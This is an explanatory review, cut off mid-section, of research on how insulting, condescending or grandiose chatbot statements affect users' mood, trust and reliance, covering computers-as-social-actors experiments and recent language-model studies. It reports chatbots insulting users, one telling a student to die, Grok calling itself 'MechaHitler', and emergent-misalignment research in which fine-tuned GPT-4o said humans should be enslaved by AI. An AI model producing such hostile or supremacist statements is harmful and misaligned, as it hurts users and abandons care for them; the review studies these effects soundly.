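# How insulting or grandiose chatbot statements change user trust, belief and behavior

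## What counts as an insulting or grandiose statement, and how its effects are measured

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn to predict the next words from huge amounts of human text. Developers then train these models further to be helpful and polite, but chatbots have still insulted users, talked down to them, and claimed to be conscious, infallible or better than human beings. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists study how such messages affect readers' mood, trust, opinions and later behavior.

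Experimenters tested how people respond to rude or boastful machines decades before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Those machines were computers and robots that followed a script, so the results may or may not apply to language models, which compose a new reply to every message.

### Definitions and borderline cases

An insulting statement is a chatbot message that attacks or belittles the user's worth, ability or character. In January 2026 a man asked Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, for help with website code. One of its replies, as translated by EyeShenzhen (2026), was "you simply waste other people's time every day."

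Condescension means talking to users as if they were less capable, informed or stable than they are, often in kind words. For example, "Take a deep breath, I know this is a lot" would be a condescending reply to a routine spreadsheet question. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complained about a similar tone.

A grandiose statement is a chatbot's inflated claim about itself, such as that it is superior to humans, never wrong, conscious or on a special mission. One example, from a 2025 experiment, is "AIs are inherently superior to humans." Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* describes a more extreme case from a California lawsuit, in which GPT-4o allegedly spoke to a user as God. An accurate claim, such as that the chatbot multiplies faster than its user, is not grandiose. Nobody knows how to check for consciousness, but a chatbot that flatly asserts it is conscious is still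 claiming more than anyone has established.

Blunt correction differs from insult because it targets the work rather than the person. "Your proof fails at step three" may sting, but it concerns the proof. Yuanbao's January replies targeted both. The chatbot attacked the man himself and, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), dismissed one of his requests as "dumb". Honest disagreement is not an insult either. A chatbot can reject a user's view of tax policy and give reasons without belittling anyone, but it becomes condescending when it attributes the disagreement to a defect in the user. Swearing alone does not make a statement insulting. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described ChatGPT using the f-word unprompted to stress how awful a fictional character's actions were.

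Then there are insults that the user asked for. Kumar (2026), in *ChatGPT Roast Trend*, described a fashion of early December 2026 in which people ask ChatGPT to mock them on the basis of their past conversations and then share the screenshots. It was a revival. Schwartz (2026), in *I tried asking ChatGPT to roast me*, had taken up the same "challenge" in June. So had Caswell (2026), in *I used ChatGPT's viral roast prompt*, who tried it for fun and found that it exposed the thinking behind her self-doubt. Consent takes a roast out of the category of insult, though evidently it does not make the content trivial. A study of roasts is poor evidence about insults that arrive unasked. (Users who insult chatbots raise the reverse question, and there are plenty of them: a third of US users, by the report that Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, covered.)

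Open insults are fairly easy to score. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, the linguists Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) give each turn of a conversation two points for every stock insulting construction, one point for every rude word and one for aiming the remark at "you", then adjust for length. Before that adjustment, "idiot" on its own scores 3 points, and adding a swearword and "you" raises the score to 5.

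The formula leaves out implied insults, which they coded separately. These include sarcasm, innuendo and polite phrases that do not fit the occasion, such as effusive thanks to someone who has just damaged your car. Condescension is mostly implied, so a score based on rude words will tend to miss it. Being indirect does not necessarily make it milder, since Culpeper found in an earlier small study that people judged unconventional rudeness to be more impolite than conventional rudeness, other things being equal.

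### How such statements arise

The most direct cause of insulting or grandiose statements is an instruction to the chatbot. Companies begin every conversation with a system prompt, text that the user normally never sees, which can give the chatbot a persona such as a patient tutor or a cynical comedian. When Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed an update that had added instructions to be unafraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering.

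Models can also pick up a hostile tone without being told to. Tantucci and Culpeper took five real quarrels over parking from YouTube videos and fed them to ChatGPT turn by turn, asking each time for the most plausible reply by one of the people involved. ChatGPT's lines were milder than the human ones overall, but they grew ruder as the quarrels went on, by about one point on the scale every 15 turns, and eventually included a threat to scratch someone's car with a key. ChatGPT also used more implied insults, such as sarcasm, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of the human turns.

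The study's design limits what one can conclude, because ChatGPT was supplying lines for a character in a fight between other people, which differs from insulting its own user. *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) also reports OpenAI's point that the conversations came from GPT-4o, a model the company no longer offers.

Long conversations are themselves a risk, because the model bases each reply on everything earlier in the conversation, including its own answers. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile in February 2023, the company said that sessions of 15 or more questions could pull it away from its intended tone, and it capped their length. Three years later, a man in Xi'an asked Tencent's Yuanbao for a festive New Year image and revised his request several times, and the chatbot replaced the greeting with an obscenity about his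 mother. Tencent attributed this to abnormal output in multi-turn interactions, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026), but did not explain what caused the abnormal output. It explained the January outburst even less, calling it a "low-probability anomaly". EyeShenzhen reported that, according to Tencent's logs, the user had done nothing to set it off.

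Finally, training can make a model broadly hostile. In 2025 Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models, training the finished models a little further on a small, specialised dataset. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the dataset held 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. It didn't label the code as flawed or mention relations between humans and machines.

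The researchers then asked the model about other topics. When they requested three philosophical thoughts, it gave the line about inherent superiority quoted above, followed by "Humans should be enslaved by AI", which is both hostile and grandiose. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Betley's group called this effect emergent misalignment. In the field, "misalignment" means AI behavior that departs from human values and intentions.

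At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and also produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. To find the cause, they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate features. One feature, which they labelled a "toxic persona", had the most control over the result. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model malicious, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them less so. Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains, and that narrow bad examples make it more likely to act like one. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to fully suppress the misalignment that the insecure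 code had caused.

Later work broadly supports this picture. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment training in four models with publicly available weights amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and suppressed those tied to the assistant's identity. However, the hostile character can vary with the training data. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a single model on six datasets produced distinct personas from different kinds of data.

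None of these percentages measures how often chatbots insult or boast. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They did not count replies that merely expressed a desire for more power, so a model could make grandiose statements and still have a low misalignment rate.

### Public episodes, 2023 to 2026

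Users have met such statements in ordinary products too.

- **February 2023:** Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, called a user wrong, confused and rude for insisting, correctly, that the year was 2023.
- **November 2024:** Google's Gemini told a graduate student who wanted help with homework that he was a burden on society and should die.
- **June 2025:** A Chinese chatbot gave a wrong campus address, stood by it and promised ¥100,000 if it was mistaken, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG; the user sued and lost.
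- **July 2025:** Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler".
- **January 2026:** Yuanbao told the man with the website code to get lost.
- **February 2026:** Yuanbao put the obscenity in the New Year image.
- **October 2026:** An AI job interviewer suggested that an applicant who was answering in gibberish might be having a breakdown, in a TikTok video that Tangermann (2026), in *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying*, described.

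This list doesn't show how often chatbots make such statements. Most of these cases became news because a user posted a screenshot or video that spread. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day, and The Star knew of no insulting reply before January. The job applicant was deliberately trying to confuse the system.

The list also doesn't cover effects. The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), an AI-written entry in that organisation's incident monitor, classifies the January insult as direct harm to a person. That may be right, but finding out whether the man's mood, trust or habits changed would require measuring them.

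### Measuring trust, belief and behavior

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to perform well or act well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. After using the chatbot, participants rate their agreement with statements such as "I can count on this system" from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings. Researchers measure mood in a similar way. Questionnaires are cheap, but they capture only what people are able and willing to report about themselves.

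To measure changes in belief, researchers ask people for their opinion before and after the conversation, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect is how much further opinions moved than in a group that talked to a neutral chatbot or to none, since answers vary anyway when people are asked the same question twice.

Behavior is what people actually do, and reliance is the part of it that concerns the system's output, such as following advice or skipping a check. A common test asks the participant for an estimate, shows the machine's advice, and asks for a final answer. The researcher then works out the weight of advice:

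weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Outside the laboratory, researchers can use a product's logs to count minutes spent, messages sent and return visits. These counts are objective but hard to interpret. A long session may mean the user was absorbed or that they stayed to argue, and people return to tools they dislike if their employer doesn't pay for any others.

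To show that an insult caused a difference, experimenters randomly assign people to an insulting or a neutral chatbot, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. They then calculate the effect size, or how big the difference is, commonly by dividing the gap between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If insulted users average 4.0 on a trust scale and the others 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the effect size is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call medium. Because the effect size is based on averages, it can hide a severe effect on a few people, such as those already in distress.

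The timing of measurement also matters. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI's psychological effects, cites an experiment in which students solved mathematics problems better with GPT-4, then did worse than a control group once they had to work alone. A researcher who measured only the first stage would have found only a benefit. Likewise, a questionnaire completed a minute after an insult cannot show whether the user returns the next day.

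Users' stated trust in a chatbot can differ from how much they rely on it. Trust includes expecting the system to perform well and expecting it to act well, and an insult mainly affects the second expectation. A programmer may give a rude chatbot low ratings on every questionnaire item and still paste in its code because the code runs. Reliance also depends on things that have little to do with trust, such as time pressure, the effort of checking and whether there is anyone else to ask. Conversely, an accountant may rate a chatbot highly and still verify every figure because the job requires it.

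## Why people respond to a machine as if it were a person

Most computer users would probably say they wouldn't try to spare a machine's feelings, but in experiments in the 1990s, researchers at Stanford University repeatedly observed people doing so. Those experiments led to a theory called computers as social actors, which holds that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers while denying that they do. If the theory is right, a user can be offended by a chatbot's message while sincerely believing that there was nobody there to insult them.

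### The politeness and reciprocity experiments

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who led the work, describe their simple method in *The Media Equation* (1996). They took a published social science rule about how people treat each other, along with the experiment behind it. Then they repeated the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people to see whether the result held. By 1996 they had 35 studies of this general kind, on television and film as well as computers. The method also produced experiments on computers that flattered their users and computers that praised themselves.

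Reeves and Nass illustrated politeness with Ed Koch, the mayor of New York, who liked to ask people how he was doing. Most people would tell Koch he was doing well but give a newspaper's pollster a less flattering answer. The answers people gave Koch would also vary less, because politeness pushes everyone toward the same reply while honest opinions differ. Reeves and Nass predicted that people would respond to a computer asking about itself as they would to Koch.

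They tested this on 22 people, one at a time:

1. A computer displayed 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked after each one how much the participant already knew. The researchers said that these answers would affect what the computer taught, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order.
2. The computer gave participants a test and showed them which answers were right.
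3. It displayed a verdict on its own teaching, which was always that it had done a great job. This made clear which answer would be the polite one.
4. Half the participants then rated the session on the same computer, judging how well 22 adjectives such as "accurate" and "friendly" described it. The other half answered identical questions on a second computer across the room.

The screen showed only text and buttons, with no face or icon. People who gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them were still more positive on 20 of the 22 adjectives than people who used a second computer, and their ratings varied less. To check whether the second computer's position had caused the difference, Reeves and Nass replaced it with a paper questionnaire. The ratings on paper were again less favorable and more varied. The pattern also held when a recorded voice taught the participants and asked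 the questions, though people were no more polite to the voice than they had been to plain text. When the researchers explained their prediction afterwards, every participant denied having softened a rating to be polite to a computer.

None of these versions included a human tutor for comparison, so they can show that people apply a social rule to computers, but not that they follow it as strongly as they would with a person.

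Rating a computer kindly also takes little effort. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people would do work for a machine that had helped them. They randomly assigned 76 people to four equal groups. Participants first used a computer for what looked like a web search, which returned either very useful or mediocre information. In a second, supposedly unrelated task, they could help a computer build a palette suited to human eyesight by comparing colors on the screen, making as many comparisons as they liked. Half did this on the computer that had run their search and half on an identical one.

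Among people who had received useful information, those who stayed with the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, against 5.9 for those who moved to another. They also worked for 104 seconds rather than 60 and reported a better mood. Both groups had received equally good search results, so a general good feeling from those results can't explain why people did more for the particular computer that had helped them.

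The experiment also produced signs of retaliation. Among people who had received mediocre information, those who stayed with the same computer did worse on the color task and felt worse than those who switched to another one. This is weaker evidence, because Fogg and Nass report no matching drop in the number of comparisons or the time spent, and people in a bad mood can make mistakes without meaning to punish anyone. They also measured quality by the number of correct comparisons, which depends partly on how many a person attempts. In addition, the computer had done a poor search, which is a failure of competence rather than an insult.

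### Exclusion by a computer

Being left out is closer to an insult, because it seems to imply something about one's worth. Psychologists often study it with Cyberball, an on-screen ball-tossing game described in *Ostracism* (Williams, 2007), a review of research on exclusion. Researchers usually tell participants that they are playing with two or three other people over the internet, and that it doesn't matter who catches the ball because the game is only an exercise in mental visualization. In fact, the program controls every other player. The game usually lasts 30 to 50 throws. Some participants get the ball regularly, while others get it once or twice near the start and never again.

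Afterwards the participants report how they felt during the game. Exclusion makes people sadder and angrier, and it lowers their sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence. Williams puts the typical effect size for self-reported distress between 1.0 and 2.0, at least double a medium effect, which is large for such a trivial event.

In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) looked for a form of exclusion from a game that was too mild to hurt. They convinced some players that they were playing against a computer. Exclusion lowered these players' self-esteem and their sense of belonging, control and meaning about as much as it did for players who thought the others were real people. A second study also varied whether players were told that the other participants, human or computer, were following a script. Exclusion was about as unpleasant even when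 players thought they faced a scripted computer, which gave them no reason to suspect malice or even a choice.

The players in the computer condition knew before the first throw that they were playing with a computer, and that knowledge gave them no detectable protection. Telling someone upset by a rude chatbot that it is only a program may therefore not stop the message from hurting. Reeves and Nass had made a similar point about horror films. Viewers can remind themselves that it is only a movie, but doing so takes effort and makes the plot hard to follow.

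Williams argues that the reaction is so strong because of evolution. For early humans, failing to notice that the group was turning on them could be fatal, while a false alarm did little harm, so people came to react to the slightest hint of exclusion. This explanation fits some odd results, though evolutionary stories are easy to invent after the fact. Players felt bad about being left out even when the people excluding them supposedly sympathized with the Australian Ku Klux Klan, and even when they lost 50 cents every time someone threw them the ball.

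However, Williams separates this immediate reaction from a later stage, in which people work out what the event meant and personality and circumstances have more influence. Thinking "it is only a program" might help a user get over an insult an hour later, even if it does nothing to prevent the initial hurt. Questionnaires about how people felt during the game cannot test that. Cyberball players also exchange no words, and the 2004 software was a simple script. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's treatment of people can hurt them, but not how much a sentence from a language model would.

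### Habit, the programmer or a mind

People can be polite to a black-and-white monitor and mind being snubbed by one. Reeves and Nass attribute this to mindless habit. They argue that human brains evolved in a world where anything that used language and took turns was a person, so those cues still trigger social behavior before people stop to think. A rival explanation is that users are responding to the programmer, a person who may deserve some courtesy. Another possibility is that users do, at some level, believe the machine has a mind.

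Reeves and Nass gave two reasons for rejecting the idea that people are responding to the programmer. First, no participants said, when asked, that they had thought about the programmer while giving their ratings. This evidence is weak because Reeves and Nass also hold that people cannot report why they respond socially to computers. Their second argument is much better. Participants who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so courtesy toward that person should have raised the ratings given on both machines. But ratings were higher only on the computer that had done the teaching.

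That argument works for the desktop experiments but less well for commercial chatbots, which come from well-known companies. A user who is insulted by Yuanbao may be angry with Tencent, the company behind it, and an experiment that measures only how angry he is won't show whether his anger is directed at the chatbot or the company.

It is harder to rule out that people attribute a mind to the machine. Reeves and Nass chose participants who used computers every day, many of whom wrote programs, so they should have been among the last people to believe that a computer had feelings. But one experiment that Williams reviews is hard to explain by habit alone. In 2006, Law and Williams stripped the human features from a game like Cyberball and dropped the instruction to visualize the scene. Exclusion then caused no distress, except in participants who came up with the idea of an agent acting by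 its own will. So exclusion seems to hurt when people picture someone doing the excluding. People can picture someone without believing that the person exists, as they do when they cry over a novel, and this may be why they can react socially to a machine and sincerely deny that it has a mind.

Whether people believe they are talking to a person or a machine still makes some difference. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, put 40 students through a mock job interview over an audio link. All heard the same ten questions in the same recorded male voice, which the researchers had distorted so that it could pass for either a person or a machine. Half the students were meant to believe that a person was interviewing them, and half that an artificially intelligent program was. At the end, the interviewer told each student whether they had got the job,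 which the researchers had decided in advance.

Hidden cameras recorded the students, and judges who did not know which group each student was in coded the tapes. On average, students smiled during about 1.3 of the ten questions with the "human" interviewer and 0.8 with the "computer". They spoke to fill a silence during 4.7 questions with the "human" and 2.8 with the "computer". The label's effect suggests that the students' social behavior was not just a habit triggered by the voice.

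On the questionnaires, however, students rated the two interviewers about equally, and their reported emotions did not depend on the label. Students who got the job were more excited and found the interviewer more likeable than those who did not, whichever interviewer they thought they had. Aharoni and Fridlund suggest that the smiles were signals to another person rather than signs of happiness, and there is little point in signaling to a machine. On that reading, people may make less effort toward a computer but still be affected by its judgment of them, which is the part that matters for insults.

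The study was too small for the absence of a difference to be strong evidence that none exists, as its authors acknowledge. They also had to drop five of their seven measures of behavior because the data were unsuitable or the judges disagreed. Many students also doubted the cover story. Belief in the "human" interviewer averaged only 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.90 for the "computer". The label could therefore affect behavior more than the study found.

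### The failed replication

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports the first exact repeat of the politeness experiment, carried out almost thirty years after the original at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the published scripts. (CASA is short for "computers as social actors".) The tutoring program again called itself "this computer", never "I", and praised its own teaching.

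In the original 1994 journal version, students who rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 on an index of positive ratings, while those who rated it on a different machine gave it 4.5. Among Heyselaar's 132 participants, both groups averaged 5.7, and the effect size was almost zero (−0.03). The spread of the ratings did not differ between the groups either.

Sample size alone makes the newer result more credible. The 1994 experiment had about ten people in each group. With so few, a difference has to reach roughly 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a small study that finds a significant effect is likely to have exaggerated it. Heyselaar recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. The newer study could have missed a small tendency to be polite, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as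 large as the 1994 experiment reported.

Heyselaar points out that people now assume computers share data through the internet, so the students may have been polite on both computers because they thought the first could see what they typed into the second. Both groups' ratings were near the 5.6 given by the polite group in 1994, which is consistent with this explanation, but the students may also have simply thought the program was fine. A paper questionnaire would have helped to separate these possibilities, but Heyselaar left it out of the replication because the change from screen to paper might itself affect the ratings.

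Heyselaar proposes that people treat technology socially while it is new to them. In the early 1990s few people had used a computer that commented on their performance, but by 2022 such computers no longer impressed people. Earlier studies seem to fit this explanation, since researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. However, this evidence is weaker because Heyselaar decided which machines counted as new after the results were known. If novelty is the cause, people should stop responding socially to chatbots as they get used to them, perhaps within a generation.

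*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) instead interprets Heyselaar's result to mean that experienced users now need stronger cues than a bare text box provides. ChatGPT's interface is also a bare text box, but its replies provide stronger cues. They are fluent, written in the first person, and respond to what the user has just typed, whereas the desktop tutor displayed the same lines to everyone. If the response depends on such cues, Heyselaar's result is weak evidence about chatbots, and people may keep responding to them as if they were people even after they become familiar.

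### Tests with language models

Researchers have since used Reeves and Nass's method with language models in place of the other person, though mostly to test social rules other than politeness in ratings. People are drawn to others who resemble them psychologically, and Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, tested whether the same is true with a language model. In three experiments with 100 people each, they prompted a model to write like someone with or without symptoms of anxiety, like an extrovert or an introvert, and like someone with the participant's own personality or its opposite. People affiliated more with a model that shared their traits, even though they knew it was artificial.

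Yet the label still changes how strongly people respond. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied 492 people and found that a language model created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reported another experiment, in which people revealed more about themselves to a chatbot they took for a person and found the conversation more supportive. Kind words have less effect when people are told that a machine wrote them. The same may be true of cruel words, but the Cyberball results are a reason to doubt that the reduction is as large, because the "computer" label made little difference to how hurt people felt.

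People are also less generous toward a partner they know is a machine. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which language models made decisions for people in such games. Players showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew a model was deciding, but behaved normally when they were unsure. This fits Reeves and Nass's rule of thumb that people treat a thing as human when in doubt, though there is less doubt when a chatbot says it is a machine.

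People mostly apply the same social rules to a machine as to a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say. People considered an equal split the most appropriate choice for both a human and a language model, but overall they judged the model's splits less appropriate than the same splits by a human. A similar double standard could make users judge a rude chatbot more harshly than a rude person, although splitting money is very different from name-calling.

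*When Trust Collides* (2025) examined whether people react more strongly to a language model than to a script, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. In a questionnaire, 86.7% of participants said they were more likely to reward or punish a language model than a program following fixed rules, and 83.3% condemned the language model more strongly for a betrayal. The model's use of natural language seems to have been one reason. Reeves and Nass would have distrusted these answers to direct questions, but the results suggest that experiments with scripted computers may understate how personally people take bad treatment by a chatbot.

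*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), an analysis of chat logs, found that users seldom said "please" in their first message, said it much more often after that, and then said it less as the conversation went on. They usually said thanks in the last message. When people talk to each other, they normally say "please" with the first request. Users may approach the chatbot as they would a search engine and adopt conversational manners once it answers. Another possible explanation is that follow-up messages more often ask for a favor, such as doing the work again.

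*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people whose politeness declined over a session, and declined faster with an AI than between humans. A humanlike avatar slowed the decline. The paper also describes a study of 25 people who were more polite to ChatGPT, and thought it more conscious, when they spoke with it than when they typed. Reeves and Nass had found that a voice added nothing, so either voices have improved or one of these small experiments is misleading. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* modestly supports Heyselaar's idea about novelty. It is a near-replication of a 2019 study on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. That style still increased social presence, the sense of dealing with someone, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

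The effect sizes from the 1990s are therefore no guide to present chatbots. There is better evidence that people can respond socially to a machine even when they know it is one. Castiello and colleagues found this with language models, and Zadro, Williams and Richardson found it for a hurtful experience. How strongly people respond depends on the cues, the label and probably how used to chatbots they are. An experiment in which people believe a human is insulting them is likely to overstate the effect of insults from what they know is a chatbot.

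The early experiments were also too short to show much about regular users. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that they typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules and kept no record of the person. A chatbot with a memory may have months of someone's confidences to draw on when it insults them, but participants at Stanford had told the NeXT computer only how much they knew about American teenagers.

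## Insults and harsh criticism: mood, self-doubt and performance

Insults and harsh criticism from machines usually put people in a worse mood, but it is much less clear whether they also make people doubt themselves or perform worse. Most of the experiments used scripted computers and robots, including a robot that told people they were terrible at a game as they played it.

### A robot that disparaged its opponent

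Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019) ran that experiment at Carnegie Mellon University with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and describe it in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*. Forty people each played 35 rounds of a strategy game across a table from the robot. Half heard encouraging remarks, such as "I have to say you are a great player." The other half heard that they were terrible players, or that their playing had become confused. The remarks had nothing to do with how anyone was playing, because a simple program had produced them in advance by filling in the blanks in stock sentences. Players saw their results only after the last round, so they couldn't check the robot's remarks against the score during the game.

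In each round the player chose one of eight gates. The screen showed the reward for choosing a gate with no guard behind it, the penalty for choosing one with a guard, and the probability of a guard, g. From these the player could work out what each gate was worth on average:

expected value = reward × (1 − g) − penalty × g

A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a 25% chance of a guard is worth 8 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 5 points. One with a reward of 5, a penalty of 3 and the same chance of a guard is worth 3.

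A perfectly rational player would always take the most valuable gate. Real players make mistakes, but they make fewer of them when the mistake would cost a lot. The quantal response model expresses this as a formula for the probability of choosing gate i:

P(i) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

Here U is a gate's expected value, the sum runs over all the gates, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly value guides the choice. A player with a λ of 0 picks at random, and as λ rises, the player picks the best gate more often. Roth and colleagues calculated the λ that best fitted each group's choices, which was 0.58 for the encouraged players and 0.51 for the disparaged ones.

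This difference is small. If the only options were the two gates above, whose values differ by 2 points, a player would choose the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2λ)). That is about 76% for an encouraged player and 73% for a disparaged one, so the disparaged player would make roughly one extra mistake in 35 rounds.

According to the paper's abstract, discouraging comments cause people to play less rationally. The results only weakly support this. Sixteen of the 20 disparaged players beat the robot, compared with 15 of the 20 encouraged players. The paper also gives no significance test for the difference in λ, so that difference may be due to chance.

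A small subgroup who played a second session gives more reason for doubt. In their first session, the disparaged players were more rational than the encouraged ones, with a λ of 0.39 against 0.23. The robot then switched its tone for each player, and the same people did better again, this time with encouragement, by 0.49 to 0.30. Players also tended to improve with practice. Differences between individual players can evidently produce gaps about twice as large as the one between the two main groups.

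The evidence on mood is stronger. Encouraged players felt happier after the game and liked the activity more, and both differences were statistically significant. The robot's tone had no detectable effect on how excited or in control players felt, though one disparaged player told the interviewer, "It kept making me doubt myself." Another player disliked some of the remarks but said, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it."

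Twelve players, eight of them in the disparaged group, thought the robot was trying to distract them. If the remarks did make anyone play worse, the cause could be distraction as easily as self-doubt.

### Praise and criticism from a computer

Pepper either encouraged or disparaged every player, so Roth and colleagues could not tell whether kind words had helped or unkind ones had hurt. Fogg and Nass (1997) included a neutral comparison in *Silicon sycophants*, in which 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or a generic response. People in the flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with the quality of their work, but they still reported a better mood, rated their own performance higher and thought better of the computer than people who got generic responses. Sincere praise had similar effects.

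Empty insults might lower people's mood, since empty compliments can lift it. Miura and Nittono tested both at Hiroshima University around 2010, in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. In their first experiment, 72 students answered 25 two-choice trivia questions. After 18 of them, the computer told the students whether they were right and added a compliment, a put-down or nothing. A student in the criticism group who answered correctly might read that this was surprising, or that the next answer would surely be wrong. The other seven questions were a simple test of reliance, in which the computer suggested that the student had chosen the wrong answer and offered a second try.

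On average, students changed their answer 1.3 times out of seven with the critical computer, 1.2 times with the flattering one and 2.1 times with the one that added no comments. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The put-downs did not significantly worsen students' mood or make them like the computer less.

Some students wrote that they found the flattery hard to believe or that it made them angry. They also rated the flattering computer as less responsible and sensible than the silent one. Miura and Nittono suspect that these students took the compliments as sarcasm.

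Their second experiment used simpler messages and Fogg and Nass's task. The student thought of a mammal, and the computer asked ten yes-or-no questions and then guessed the animal, nearly always wrongly. The student then wrote a new question to help the computer improve. The critical computer usually responded with a complaint, for instance that the student was not very good at writing questions.

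This time, the 50 students whose answers Miura and Nittono analyzed liked the critical computer less. They gave it 3.7 out of 7 for friendliness, compared with 4.6 for both the flattering and the silent computer. Flattery made students calmer, but criticism did not significantly increase their negative feelings or lower their self-esteem. One reason may be that the researchers had told everyone the feedback was random.

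At the end, the computer asked for help entering data about more animals. Students offered to enter an average of 5.4 animals for the critical computer, 4.7 for the flattering one and 3.6 for the silent one, and again the differences could be due to chance. They disliked the critical computer, but there was no sign that they punished it by refusing to help.

These experiments don't establish that people take advice from a rude computer as readily as from a polite one. The dislike appeared only in the second experiment, and only the first measured whether students took advice. Both experiments were also small enough to miss a moderate effect. Miura and Nittono do cite some support for the idea, a 2008 experiment in which flattery made people like and trust a computer more without making them accept more of its suggestions.

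In *Person versus computer mediated feedback* (1993), even civil feedback left people less motivated than no feedback, whether it came from a person or a computer. Feedback from a person could also harm performance, depending on the recipient's self-esteem and self-consciousness. Perhaps people who worry about how they come across worry less in front of a machine. That would fit the mock job interviews in which students smiled less at an interviewer they thought was a computer.

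### Whether critics seem cleverer

People may dislike a critic and still respect the critic's judgment. The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested this in a 1983 paper, "Brilliant but Cruel". According to The Dish (2014), she showed 55 students excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same person, after removing the reviewer's name and altering the wording. The students thought negative reviewers were more intelligent than positive ones. They also found the negative reviewers less likeable, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*.

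The available evidence suggests that the same is not true of machines. If it were, a contemptuous chatbot might gain authority, and users might check its answers less. Miura and Nittono's students rated how insightful, intelligent and useful the computer was, giving the critical one 3.8 out of 10, the flattering one 3.4 and the silent one 4.3. None of these differences was statistically significant.

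In the mock job interviews, Aharoni and Fridlund found that rejected students thought less of the interviewer's expertise than accepted students did, whether they believed the interviewer was a person or a computer. Students rejected by the "computer" also tended to rate it as less intelligent and less objective, but this tendency was weak and not statistically significant.

Amabile's students judged a critic of somebody else's book, but the people in these experiments judged someone who had criticized them, which gave them a motive to decide that the critic didn't know much. A chatbot might therefore seem sharp when it harshly criticizes a stranger's essay, but merely unfair when it does the same to the user's own. Researchers could easily test this with a language model by changing only whose essay it criticizes.

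### Rude language models

Experiments in which a language model is rude to its own user are still rare. One is *Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University that offers weak evidence. Ludlage had 104 people chat for about four minutes with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its instructions made it either polite or rude but ruled out slurs, threats and hateful content. Ludlage told some participants they were talking to a chatbot and others they were talking to another participant.

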